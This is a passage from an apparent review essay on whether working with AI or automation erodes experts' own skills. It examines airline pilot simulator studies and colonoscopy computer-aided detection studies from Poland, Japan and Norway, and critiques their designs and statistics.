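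Macnamara and colleagues argue that AI could cause more skill loss than older automation because it takes over more of the thinking. They add that experts might not notice the loss, since their assisted work would still go well. Their argument is theoretical, and at the time they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills.

Occasional practice seems to slow the loss. In studies where people had some opportunity to perform the task during the break, Tatel found that the monthly loss of accuracy was 0.06 standard deviations smaller, compared with an average loss of 0.08. There was no clear benefit for speed. Only a tenth of the accuracy results came from such studies, which may have differed in other ways. Still, the result gives some support to having overseers do a few cases without AI.

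Watching a task may help less than practising it, or may help with different things. During the eight-week break in the naval experiment, Arthur and colleagues gave some trainees short weekly videos that showed and explained bad and good play. These trainees did no better than the others on the mission they had practised, but they scored 0.38 standard deviations higher on the new one.

This result is mildly encouraging for oversight, where unfamiliar problems matter most. But the group that watched the videos included 22 volunteers, while the comparison group included 54 people who had ignored an offer to watch them. The volunteers were more confident and more eager to master the task, which may explain some of the difference. AI output also rarely comes with a clear explanation of what went wrong.

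Supervising an AI could, in some respects, weaken a skill more than complete disuse would. If later learning interferes with older skills, a radiologist who gets used to waiting for the AI to mark a scan may find it harder to search one alone. Overseers could therefore lose more skill than retention studies have found.

### One session and three possible years

Suppose an experiment finds that people score 0.20 standard deviations lower immediately after one session with AI. A professional then has one such session every working day for a year, or about 250 sessions. The loss at the end depends on what happens between sessions. Here are three possible rules:

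- **The loss vanishes overnight.** Each session lowers performance by 0.20, but the person fully recovers by the next morning.
- **The loss levels off at 0.5.** Each session covers 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 0.5. After *n* sessions, the loss is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ).
- **The loss adds up in full.** After *n* sessions, it is 0.20 × *n*.

| Time of test | Vanishes overnight | Levels off | Adds up |
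|---|---|---|---|
| Just after session 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The next morning | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Just after session 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Just after session 5 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Just after session 250 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 50.00 |

A loss of 50 standard deviations is impossible. The average gains from training in Tatel's data were between about 1.5 and 2.5 standard deviations, so people losing 0.20 per session would lose all of that gain within 8 to 13 sessions. The loss could still add up in full for the first week or two, then stop once the gain was gone.

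All three rules predict the same result after one session, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer any of them. Recruiting more people would only make the estimate of 0.20 more precise.

A test the next morning, before any more AI use, would show whether the loss vanishes overnight. Telling the other two possibilities apart takes more sessions. After the second session, their predicted losses are 0.32 and 0.40, and researchers would need roughly 2,500 people in each of the AI and comparison groups to distinguish them reliably. After the fifth session, the predicted losses are 0.46 and 1.00, and about 60 people per group would be enough.

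Even a week of tests could miss slow skill decay. At Tatel's rate of 0.08 standard deviations a month, someone would lose only about 0.02 in five working days, but nearly 1 in a year. That loss could build up even if the immediate drop of 0.20 disappeared every night. To detect it, researchers would have to repeat the morning tests over many months and compare the results with those of people who did the same work without AI. They should also test different people on each date, because each test without AI gives participants some practice, and the study is trying to measure the effect of going without it.

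## Evidence from airline pilots

Airline pilots learn a demanding skill, hand much of it over to automation and stay responsible for the result. They have worked this way for decades, and many professionals are starting to do the same with AI. Pilots are therefore a good group for studying whether years of supervising automation make experts worse at the underlying job.

Most studies of pilots are cross-sectional, meaning researchers test each person once and compare people or tasks. In a longitudinal study, researchers test the same people at different times, which can show whether they got worse. Researchers use words such as "erosion" and "degradation" for both kinds of result, so readers can easily mistake a difference between two groups of pilots for a measured decline.

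### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working pilots of the Boeing 747-400. They averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft's progress along it. Each pilot spent about five hours in the study and flew around Memphis, an airport new to most of them. The copilot, who worked for the researchers, carried out orders but did not point out mistakes.

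To test manual control, the researchers had pilots fly with the autopilot, by hand with a flight director (a display that shows them how to steer), and by hand with only the basic instruments. During the arrival, pilots strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 4 of 48 occasions with the autopilot, 11 with only the flight director and 7 with neither. They missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet once with the autopilot and five times in each of the other two conditions. None of these differences was statistically significant, though a study of 16 people could easily miss a real one.

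Pilots' performance with and without the flight director differed most when they broke off a landing and climbed away. They strayed from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions with the flight director and 2 of 32 without it. If their hand control had badly decayed, they should have done worse without the flight director's help. Casner and colleagues concluded that hand control and instrument scanning were rusty but mostly intact.

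The pilots did worse at navigating by radio beacons, without the flight management computer or its map. All of them had trained to do this, but none still practised it. Few had forgotten how to work the equipment, since 15 of the 16 could tune in a beacon and 15 could fly to one. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping up this mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". Seven pilots misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and four did not begin a descent that they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot made no errors.

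The researchers also secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, and introduced three faults.

| Pilots who (out of 16) | Altimeter fault | Heading fault | Airspeed fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |

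Almost all the pilots noticed each fault, but many did not act on it in time. With the faulty airspeed reading, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. At the first warning, 14 pilots correctly lowered the nose, but only five added power. Pilots whose airline training had sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest.

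This part of the study is closer to the oversight task than any of the short AI experiments. It suggests that pilots can notice a fault and still fail to deal with it properly, and that these pilots would have looked nearly perfect on a test of noticing alone. However, the faults were in the instruments, not the automation. With the altimeter fault, 12 pilots wrongly followed the broken instrument and disregarded the flight director, so they would have done better to rely on the automation.

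### Wandering minds and a missing baseline

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task, something else related to the flight, or something unrelated. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20 per cent of the time with the flight management computer and 5 per cent without it. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed reading failed (0.76). Mind-wandering had no significant relation to errors in hand control.

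Casner and colleagues infer that pilots may keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing, and lose them if they let it run. This is plausible, and would mean that supervising a machine can be a form of practice. But some pilots may simply be more distractible, and may have made more mistakes in any cockpit, including an old one. The correlations are also imprecise. With 16 pilots, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.56 runs from about 0.09 to 0.83.

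The study is cross-sectional, with no baseline from before the pilots moved to automated cockpits and no comparison group of similar pilots who had kept flying without automation. The results therefore show what the pilots could do in 2014 or shortly before, but not how much skill they had lost.

The contrast between steering and navigating has the same weakness. Pilots may have made more navigation errors because the navigation tasks were harder. Steering may also have held up better because many pilots still practised it. Eleven of the 16 switched off the autopilot at least sometimes to maintain their skill, while none navigated by beacons alone. Only 13 recalled much early training with puzzling instrument readings, so the poor handling of faults may partly reflect skills that some pilots never learned.

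### Four months away from the trainer

Casner and colleagues compare their results with those of an older experiment that, unlike theirs, followed the same people over time. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after a four-month break. Casner and colleagues call these people "pilots", but Gardlin and Sitterley (1972), summarizing the experiment's original 1960 report in *Degradation of Learned Skills*, describe them as 26 undergraduates. The students had four hours of classes and then five or ten 50-minute sessions in a Link trainer, an early flight simulator.

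After the break, the error rate on procedures, such as checklists and emergency drills, rose by about 20 percentage points among students who had trained for five sessions and 17 points among those who had trained for ten. Control of the aircraft declined less. The five-session group got significantly worse at holding altitude, bank and airspeed, and the ten-session group only at holding airspeed. Both groups needed two to four sessions to regain their earlier control.

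This longitudinal experiment supports the idea that mental flying skills fade faster than physical ones. But it tested beginners after a complete break from flying, so it provides no direct evidence about experts who fly every week with the autopilot on.

Later writers have confused the two studies. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, reports that Casner and colleagues found cognitive flying skills decline by about 30 per cent over four months without practice, and uses the figure to help estimate how often pilots should train. But Casner's pilots had not stopped flying, and they took the tests only once. Both numbers appear in Casner's paper, but 30 per cent is the share of the variation in navigation errors that mind-wandering accounted for, and four months is the length of the break in Mengelkoch's experiment.

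### Recent hand-flying

In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) gave airline pilots a demanding manual flying task, and an examiner judged that a significant proportion of them flew it poorly. Pilots who had recently flown more by hand did better, particularly at holding airspeed, while manual experience from earlier in their careers made less difference. If recent practice caused the better performance, long experience gives pilots who stop flying by hand only limited protection against losing the skill.

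Ebbatson's comparison is cross-sectional, though, so the causation could run the other way. Airlines often let pilots choose when to switch off the autopilot, and those who fly well by hand may choose to do so more often.

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann compared long-haul and short-haul crews. This partly avoids the problem because route length affects how much practice pilots get. The 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach, a guided descent to the runway, using basic instruments. Haslbeck and Hörmann concluded that long-haul crews needed more support to maintain their manual skills, and recommended extra training or more frequent switches between long and short routes.

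A cross-sectional comparison can't establish that automation "erodes" fine-motor skills, as the paper's subtitle says. Long-haul pilots spend long hours on autopilot, but they also make only a few flights a month and so get fewer take-offs and landings. Short-haul pilots use automation too, so the difference between the crews may have more to do with how often they land than with how much of each flight is automated. Another cross-sectional study, *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), also found that performance varied with practice and training among 57 Airbus pilots.

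An article from the Flight Safety Foundation describes a test in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. Their performance fell below the standard for the US airline pilot certificate, although they had rated their own skills highly. The pilots were tested only once, with no baseline for comparison.

These results conflict with those of Casner and colleagues less than they seem to. Casner's team counted an altitude error only when the pilot was more than 300 feet out, and a course error only when the course needle reached the end of its scale, so pilots could fly fairly imprecisely without exceeding either limit. Ebbatson also analysed how pilots moved the controls, which can reveal differences that the aircraft's path does not. Casner's pilots, Ebbatson's pilots and Mengelkoch's better-trained students were all weak at holding airspeed. Hand control probably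 does get rusty, especially control of speed, but not as badly as navigation did in the 747 study.

Ebbatson describes an accident that involved both kinds of skill. The crew of an Airbus A321 chose to fly an approach to East Midlands airport by hand, but forgot to select the flight director mode that would have guided their descent. They noticed that they were slightly too high, switched the flight director off and continued on basic instruments. The error was still easy to correct, but the pilot let the speed fall too far and landed heavily, and the tail struck the runway. Investigators named inadequate manual flying skill as a significant factor. The crew would have needed less manual skill if they had set up the automation correctly.

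### Pilots who stopped flying

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), examined pilots who had stopped flying airliners altogether. In its cross-sectional part, 24 pilots flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eight had recent experience, eight had been away for 6 to 12 months, and eight had been away for 12 to 24 months.

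Pilots who had been away for more than a year were more likely to select the wrong automatic mode and had trouble finding information in the flight computer. When a controller asked for a faster climb, they took 5 to 8 seconds longer to act. They still understood the basic principles of flight and remembered the terrain and traffic patterns at airports they knew. All 24 pilots made stable approaches and landed.

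Time away did not explain every weakness. Half of the 24 pilots made mistakes when programming a holding pattern, the loop an aircraft flies while waiting to land, and the pilots with recent experience did no better than the others. Lubold and colleagues suggest that some may never have learned the task well, and that a routine can become so automatic that people forget the knowledge behind it. The groups also differed in age. In the Airbus half of the study, the pilots with recent experience averaged 58 years old and those in both away groups about 65. In the Boeing half, the three averages were 48, 60 and 65. With four pilots in each group, nobody can separate the effect of time away from the effect of age.

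Eleven of the pilots who had been away returned for a second test after five more months without airline flying. Ten made stable approaches again, and the other realised that the aircraft was not ready to land and broke off the approach. Two forgot to arm the system that captures the landing guidance. But no pilots with recent experience repeated the test, so the effect of the extra months away cannot be separated from the effect of taking the test a second time.

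One sign of decline in the follow-up may be a marking error. Five pilots agreed to climb from 26,000 to 32,000 feet within three minutes, and the researchers report that three of them misjudged the rate of climb they needed. The correct rate is 2,000 feet a minute, but the report gives 1,666 because it puts the difference between the two altitudes at 5,000 feet instead of 6,000. If the researchers marked the pilots against the 1,666 figure, they would have counted the right answer as wrong.

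The losses in this study also differ from those in the 747 study. Pilots who stop flying lose familiarity with the automation, while working pilots, who use it every day, may instead lose the skills it replaces. A doctor returning from a year's leave and a doctor who has spent the year working with AI could likewise have different weaknesses, so studies of time away are an imperfect guide to the effects of automation.

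The pandemic kept far more pilots on the ground, but the evidence from it is cruder. Rajee Olaganathan of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University searched a US database of voluntary safety reports for incidents tied to a lack of proficiency. According to Fortune (2021), the search found one in the eight months before March 2020 and ten in the next eight, all involving problems with landing. These counts don't track individual pilots over time. Airlines were flying less, so the rate per flight rose even more than the count, but worry about pilots being out of practice may also have encouraged people to file reports. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Safety Issue Report* (2021) assessed the risk of losing skills and knowledge through lack of recent practice.

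### The laboratory and the cockpit compared

Few of these studies followed anyone over time, and those that did tested people who had stopped flying.

| Study | Design | People | Main comparison | Weaker skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mengelkoch and colleagues | Longitudinal | 26 students | Before and after four months without practice | Procedures, more than control |
| Ebbatson | Cross-sectional | Airline pilots | More or less recent hand-flying | Manual control, especially airspeed |
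| Casner and colleagues | Cross-sectional | 16 airline pilots | Different tasks and levels of automation | Tracking position, handling faults |
| Haslbeck and Hörmann | Cross-sectional | 126 airline pilots | Long-haul and short-haul crews | Fine manual control |
| Lubold and colleagues, first part | Cross-sectional | 24 airline pilots | Recent experience and up to two years away | Knowledge of the automation, gathering information, estimating |
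| Lubold and colleagues, follow-up | Longitudinal | 11 of the same pilots | Before and after five more months away | Finding information, some monitoring |

In the closest laboratory parallel to the AI experiments, Volz and Dorneich (2020) studied flight planning with an automated aid that they later took away. Lubold and colleagues cite the study as early evidence that automation may contribute to a loss of the cognitive skills needed for manual planning calculations. This agrees with the 747 study, in which pilots also struggled most with mental work that a computer normally does. It also fits Mengelkoch's finding that procedural skills faded more than control skills. But flight planning does not involve steering an aircraft, so the study cannot show whether steering skills would have declined less.

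The laboratory and pilot studies found similar kinds of skill to be most at risk. Mengelkoch's students lost a measured amount of skill over a known period, but the starting skill of Casner's pilots and the amount they lost are unknown, so nobody can work out how large a laboratory effect becomes after a career in the cockpit.

The agreement between these studies gives even less support to predictions from a ten-minute experiment. None of these studies measured a pilot's drop in performance just after losing automation and then checked whether it predicted that pilot's skill years later. Some of the weakness they found may also have been temporary. The pilots in Lubold's study who had been away recalled more as the session went on, and Mengelkoch's students soon regained their skill at controlling the aircraft.

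### Checks, licences and flight recorders

Aviation also differs from most workplaces that use AI in regularly testing its experts. Leonidov reports that US airline pilots have annual proficiency checks, which include simulator tests, and that European rules require pilots to pass a check every 12 months to keep their rating for a type of aircraft. Since 2019, airlines have also had to train pilots to prevent and recover from a loss of control. Airliners record flight data, which airlines can search for unstable approaches and other lapses. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires competent overseers but no recurring test of their competence.

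A pilot can satisfy the rules and still be out of practice. Casner and colleagues note that US pilots can go up to six months without flying before they lose the right to fly on instruments, although Mengelkoch's students had clearly got worse after four months. During the pandemic, the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *CALLBACK* bulletin drew attention to the difference between being legally current and being proficient.

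Regulators encourage hand-flying more than they require it. According to Leonidov, EASA recommended in 2013 that airlines include it in recurrent training and encourage it on ordinary flights where practical. The FAA gave similar advice that year, and in 2017 recommended that airlines let pilots disconnect the autopilot as often as was safe. Its 2022 guidance, Advisory Circular 120-123, treats manual flying and supervising automation as parts of one job, called flightpath management. But Leonidov notes that the rules don't specifically require manual practice between annual checks, and that the checks don't consistently assess manual flying as a separate skill.

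The US transport department's Inspector General found that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand, according to 50SkyShades' *FAA failing to ensure airline pilots retain flying skills, report shows*. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans that investigators reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring, the part of a pilot's job that most resembles overseeing AI.

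Disconnecting the autopilot may not be enough either, because it gives pilots practice at steering, while the most serious errors in the 747 study came from losing track of position and mishandling faults. Casner and colleagues recommend practising those skills directly, in flight or on a simulator. They also suggest training pilots to monitor more actively, but doubt whether people can keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails. If a hospital or software company copied aviation by scheduling sessions without AI, staff would need to use them to practise difficult judgements, not just routine work.

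Pilots are an uncertain guide to other professions. They may have kept more skill than other experts would, because airlines retrain or remove those who fail their skill checks. Studies of working pilots therefore rarely include those whose skills declined most. A programmer or radiologist without such checks could decline further before anyone noticed. AI may also take over more of the reasoning than an autopilot does, as Macnamara and colleagues argue, leaving its users with less mental practice.

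In other respects, overseeing automation is harder in the cockpit than in most workplaces. Cockpit automation fails so rarely that pilots get little practice at noticing its failures, whereas people who work with error-prone AI may correct it every day. Pilots also have only seconds to respond to a stall warning, while a programmer who suspects a bug can usually stop and look things up. In the 747 study, the copilot had also agreed to keep quiet about the pilots' mistakes, though a second pilot on a real flight would be expected to speak up.

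## Evidence from colonoscopy

Few of the studies of pilots measured anyone's skill before automation was introduced. Skill before and after is easier to compare in colonoscopy, because clinics record what doctors find in each examination. An endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while pulling the camera back out, looking mainly for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher ADRs tend to get fewer bowel cancers later.

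Many clinics have added computer-aided detection (CADe), software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. Three studies measured how well experienced doctors detect growths without CADe after they have worked with it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reported a marked fall in detection at four Polish centres. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline at a Japanese hospital. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no significant change at three Norwegian clinics.

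| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 53, no novices | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Colonoscopies analysed | 2,177 | 4,712 | 5,013 |
| Length of study | 6 months | 3 years | About 3.5 years |
| When doctors worked without CADe | Before it arrived, then on AI-free days | In rooms that did not have it | Before it arrived, then after its removal |
| Measure | ADR | Trend in ADR | Share of patients with a polyp of 5 mm or more |
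| Result without CADe | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline | 28.3% before, 27.2% after (experienced doctors) |

The Polish study could have found a loss of skill that wasn't there, and the other two could have missed one that was.

### A 6-point fall in Poland

The four Polish centres introduced CADe in late 2021 as part of a trial in which the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted colonoscopies from roughly the three months before CADe was introduced with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience, so they were the kind of experts the short experiments mostly leave out.

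Before CADe was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma or a cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). On AI-free days afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed all the adenomas in about 6 more patients per 100 than before.

The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, though this change was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the main result, because both measures fell by about a fifth and the average is less precise. Advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal and more likely to become cancer, hardly changed, at 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. This might suggest that any extra misses were among the less dangerous growths, but doctors found so few advanced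 adenomas that the true number could have risen or fallen by about half.

The detection rate fell by 12 percentage points at the centre with the highest starting rate and by 8 at the next highest, and the paper's counts imply falls of about 4 points and 1 point at the other two. Budzyń and colleagues accept that the larger falls could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by a more ordinary one. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4. By a rough calculation, the five women account for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detections. Such a large difference between the women and the men is odd if AI weakens experts in general. But groups this small can differ by luck, and only four of the 19 endoscopists had a higher rate afterwards than before.

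### The detection rate with the AI switched on

In the Polish paper's supplementary analysis, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3 per cent) on days when the AI was on. That is lower than the rate they had achieved without AI a few months earlier, which complicates the usual reading of the paper.

| Comparison | Difference in ADR (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, after CADe arrived, minus unassisted before | −6.0 | −10.5 to −1.6 |
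| With AI on, minus unassisted before | −3.1 | −7.5 to +1.4 |
| With AI on, minus unassisted in the same months | +3.0 | −1.5 to +7.5 |

These crude intervals treat every colonoscopy as independent, but the same 19 doctors did all of them, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

One would expect the rate with AI to be higher than the old unassisted rate. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which the same device raised the ADR by about 20 per cent in relative terms. A similar gain would have taken the Polish doctors from their old unassisted rate of 28.4 per cent to about 34 per cent. Something seems to have lowered detection on AI days as well. The cause could be lost skill, if the doctors had also become less careful when the AI was on. It could equally be a change in the patients or the workload, which would have lowered the rate on days with and without AI.

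The size of the skill loss depends on what one assumes about the software:

- If the AI adds 3 points to whatever a doctor can do alone, there is no need to suppose that the patients or workload changed, and the whole 6-point fall could be lost skill.
- If the AI exactly makes up for any lost skill, the 3.1-point shortfall on AI days must come from the patients or the workload. That leaves about 3 points of lost skill.
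- If the AI raises detection to 20 per cent above the old unassisted rate, the patients or workload must have lowered it by almost 9 points. That is more than the entire fall, so no skill need have been lost.

The Polish data are consistent with all of these. They are also consistent with no real shortfall on AI days, because the interval for that difference includes zero.

Budzyń and colleagues instead argue from the same numbers that doctors in the unassisted groups of many randomized trials of CADe may already have lost some skill through using AI, which would make the software look better than it is. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, avoided a comparison with doctors whom AI had deskilled by randomly choosing which US Veterans Health Administration facilities received CADe. Calafiore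 (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that the ADR rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at the 42 facilities with the devices and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at 97 facilities without them.

The Veterans study didn't measure what doctors could do alone after using the software. But it included clinics that went through the same months without AI, a comparison the Polish study lacked. If detection had also fallen at similar Polish clinics without AI, the AI could hardly have been the cause.

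### More patients from the waiting list

The median age of patients at the Polish centres fell from 62 to 59, and the share of men rose from 38 to 45 per cent. Doctors in this study found adenomas in 36 per cent of patients aged 60 or over but only 15 per cent of younger ones, and more often in men than in women. By a rough calculation, the change in age would lower the ADR by about 1 percentage point and the higher share of men would raise it by about half a point. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, the estimated effect of AI exposure barely changed.

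Differences that nobody recorded are harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, early in the second period. This let the centres take more patients from the waiting list who had symptoms or other medical reasons for an examination. The number of these diagnostic colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients from the waiting list might have been less urgent cases, with fewer adenomas to find. The reason for the examination was "unknown" for more than a third of patients in each period, so adjusting for it could remove only part of any such difference.

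If patients had become healthier, doctors would probably also have found fewer advanced adenomas and cancers. They found about as many advanced adenomas as before, and cancers in 8 patients compared with 6. This counts slightly against the idea that patients were healthier, but the numbers are too small to settle it.

Workload is another possibility, though the jump from 795 to 1,382 may exaggerate how much busier the doctors became, because it covers only diagnostic colonoscopies and the suspension removed screening ones. The best evidence of hurrying would be the withdrawal time, the minutes doctors spent inspecting the bowel on the way out, but the study had no data on it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, highlights this gap and suspects that differences between the patients remained after adjustment. Zhou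 also points out that the overall unassisted detection rate, 25.7 per cent, was below the American target of 35 per cent, so the result may not apply to doctors with higher detection rates.

Budzyń and colleagues chose a short period and argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to get better or worse over a few months for other reasons. That is a fair answer to the objection that skills drifted on their own, but it doesn't address a sudden change in the mix of patients. Comparing AI-free days in December with those from January onwards might have helped, although so little data would have shown only a large difference.

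### Letters to the journal

Even if AI did cause the fall, ordinary forgetting is an unlikely explanation. In the second period, the doctors still did almost half of the analysed colonoscopies without AI, so they practised regularly. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to decision support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. Doctors could change in this way without losing the skill. The study had no washout period, so it can't show whether their detection would have recovered after a few weeks without the software.

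Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish paper, propose "skill reallocation", in which people practise part of a task less once a tool reliably takes it over, and give more attention to the other parts. An endoscopist might watch each frame less closely but take more care to expose the whole lining. This could be a net benefit while the AI is on. But the ADR without AI depends on both skills, so a lower rate suggests that any gain in exposing the lining did not make up for the loss in watching.

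They recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without AI, and schedule regular practice with the AI off. Measuring both is sensible, since the fall in detection at the Polish centres would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The case for AI-free practice is less clear, because those centres already had AI-free days and detection fell on those days. If the doctors did lose skill, spending nearly half their time without AI was not enough to prevent it.

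In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov discuss sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also lead to cancer but were not counted in the Polish ADR. Replying to the letters for the Polish team, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that a loss could be larger for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort, but nobody has tested this. They also describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for trials to test whether the effect is real. They were less cautious in their paper's discussion section, where they wrote of a "detrimental effect on endoscopist capability".

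The reply also says that detection fell "once AI was withdrawn", but the centres never withdrew it. Doctors switched between days with and without AI, which may matter when comparing the Polish result with the Norwegian one.

### Three years in Japan

Okumura and colleagues studied one hospital from 2021 to 2023. Half of its endoscopy rooms had CADe, and the hospital divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers matched patients on age, sex, bowel preparation and the reason for the examination, which left 2,356 in each group. *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*, a 2025 conference abstract by Misawa, Kudo and colleagues on the same study, reports an ADR of 40.5 per cent with CADe and 32.4 per cent without.

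The researchers used a cumulative sum chart to see whether unassisted detection changed over time. The chart shows a running score that moves one way when a doctor finds an adenoma and the other way when the doctor finds none. The two steps differ in size so that the score stays roughly level for a doctor who just meets a chosen standard. Doctors whose ADR was at least 25 per cent before CADe arrived did better than the acceptable standard in their unassisted colonoscopies. Those who started below 25 per cent showed no significant change.

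Okumura and colleagues interpret the first group's chart as faster learning, but the chart of a doctor who started above the standard and never changed would also move steadily in the right direction. If the standard were 25 per cent, a doctor who fell from 40 to 34 per cent would still look good, and the only sign of the decline would be a shallower slope. The chart is therefore better evidence against a collapse in skill than against a loss as large as the Polish one.

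There are also few data on each doctor. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that there were 53 endoscopists, which means an average of about 44 unassisted colonoscopies each in the matched sample, spread over three years.

The Japanese study had no comparison group of doctors who never used CADe. Doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, which Pedersen and colleagues point out makes the result hard to interpret. If the doctors would have improved by 5 points without AI but instead stayed level, the study would have found no decline even though AI had held them back. The Polish study covered a short period, so this problem affects it less.

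An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, favourably describes the study as the first robust evidence that long-term use doesn't deskill endoscopists. It also notes that the study covered only one centre and that the research team included developers of CADe systems. The editorial is wrong that the fall in Poland was largest among less experienced endoscopists, because all 19 were experienced.

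Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, also noticed that doctors in the Japanese data found more cancers and more high-grade adenomas, the most abnormal kind, in the rooms without CADe. They suggest that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers attribute the difference to small numbers and unmeasured differences between patients.

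The counts in the reply are more informative than the percentages. It reports high-grade adenomas as 4.6 per cent without CADe and 3.0 per cent with it, but these are apparently shares of the growths found, and doctors found more growths with CADe. The two groups had the same number of patients, so their counts are directly comparable. There were 79 high-grade adenomas without CADe and 72 with it, a small difference. There were 31 cancers without CADe and 16 with it, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

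The cancers averaged about 2 centimetres, and experienced doctors would seldom miss one that size. It seems more likely that sicker patients happened to go to the rooms without CADe. But that would also weaken the reassuring result, because sicker patients probably have more adenomas, which would raise the unassisted detection rate.

### Norway takes the software away

Pedersen and colleagues had 13 doctors each do a series of colonoscopies without CADe, then a series with it, and then another without it, so each doctor's results could be compared across the three series. Six doctors were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

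| Doctors | Before CADe | With CADe | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 304 of 1,075 (28.3%) | 291 of 1,088 (26.7%) | 284 of 1,045 (27.2%) |
| Inexperienced | 216 of 678 (31.9%) | 257 of 651 (39.5%) | 173 of 476 (36.3%) |

Among the experienced doctors, the rate after CADe was removed was 1.1 points lower than before it was introduced, with a crude 95 per cent interval from a fall of 4.9 points to a rise of 2.7. This is evidence against a fall of 6 points, but it is compatible with a fall of 4, which would be worth worrying about. Ruling out a 4-point fall would take a larger study.

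The Norwegian result also doesn't clearly contradict the Polish one. The two changes differ by 4.9 points, but the interval for that difference runs from about −0.9 to 10.8, so the true difference could be zero. One abstract reports a "significant fall" and the other "no deskilling", which makes the studies seem to disagree more than they do.

Three of the experienced doctors had lower rates at the end and three had higher ones. The largest changes were a fall of almost 8 points and a rise of 13. Each doctor did between 47 and 260 colonoscopies in the last phase, so changes this large could easily be due to chance.

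The Norwegian measure may have missed a loss in detection. CADe mostly helps doctors find very small adenomas. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomized trial from 2026, the extra adenomas found with CADe were mainly tiny. If doctors come to depend on the software to find these, removing it would mainly reduce their detection of growths that the Norwegian measure didn't count. The Polish figures are compatible with this, because the ADR fell while the number of advanced adenomas stayed the same. A loss confined to tiny adenomas would also matter less to patients, because few such adenomas become dangerous.

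Another weakness of the measure is that doctors estimated the size of each polyp themselves, by comparing it with an instrument. A doctor who began recording 4 mm polyps as 5 mm would appear to have improved. But the measure does include serrated lesions, which the Polish ADR leaves out.

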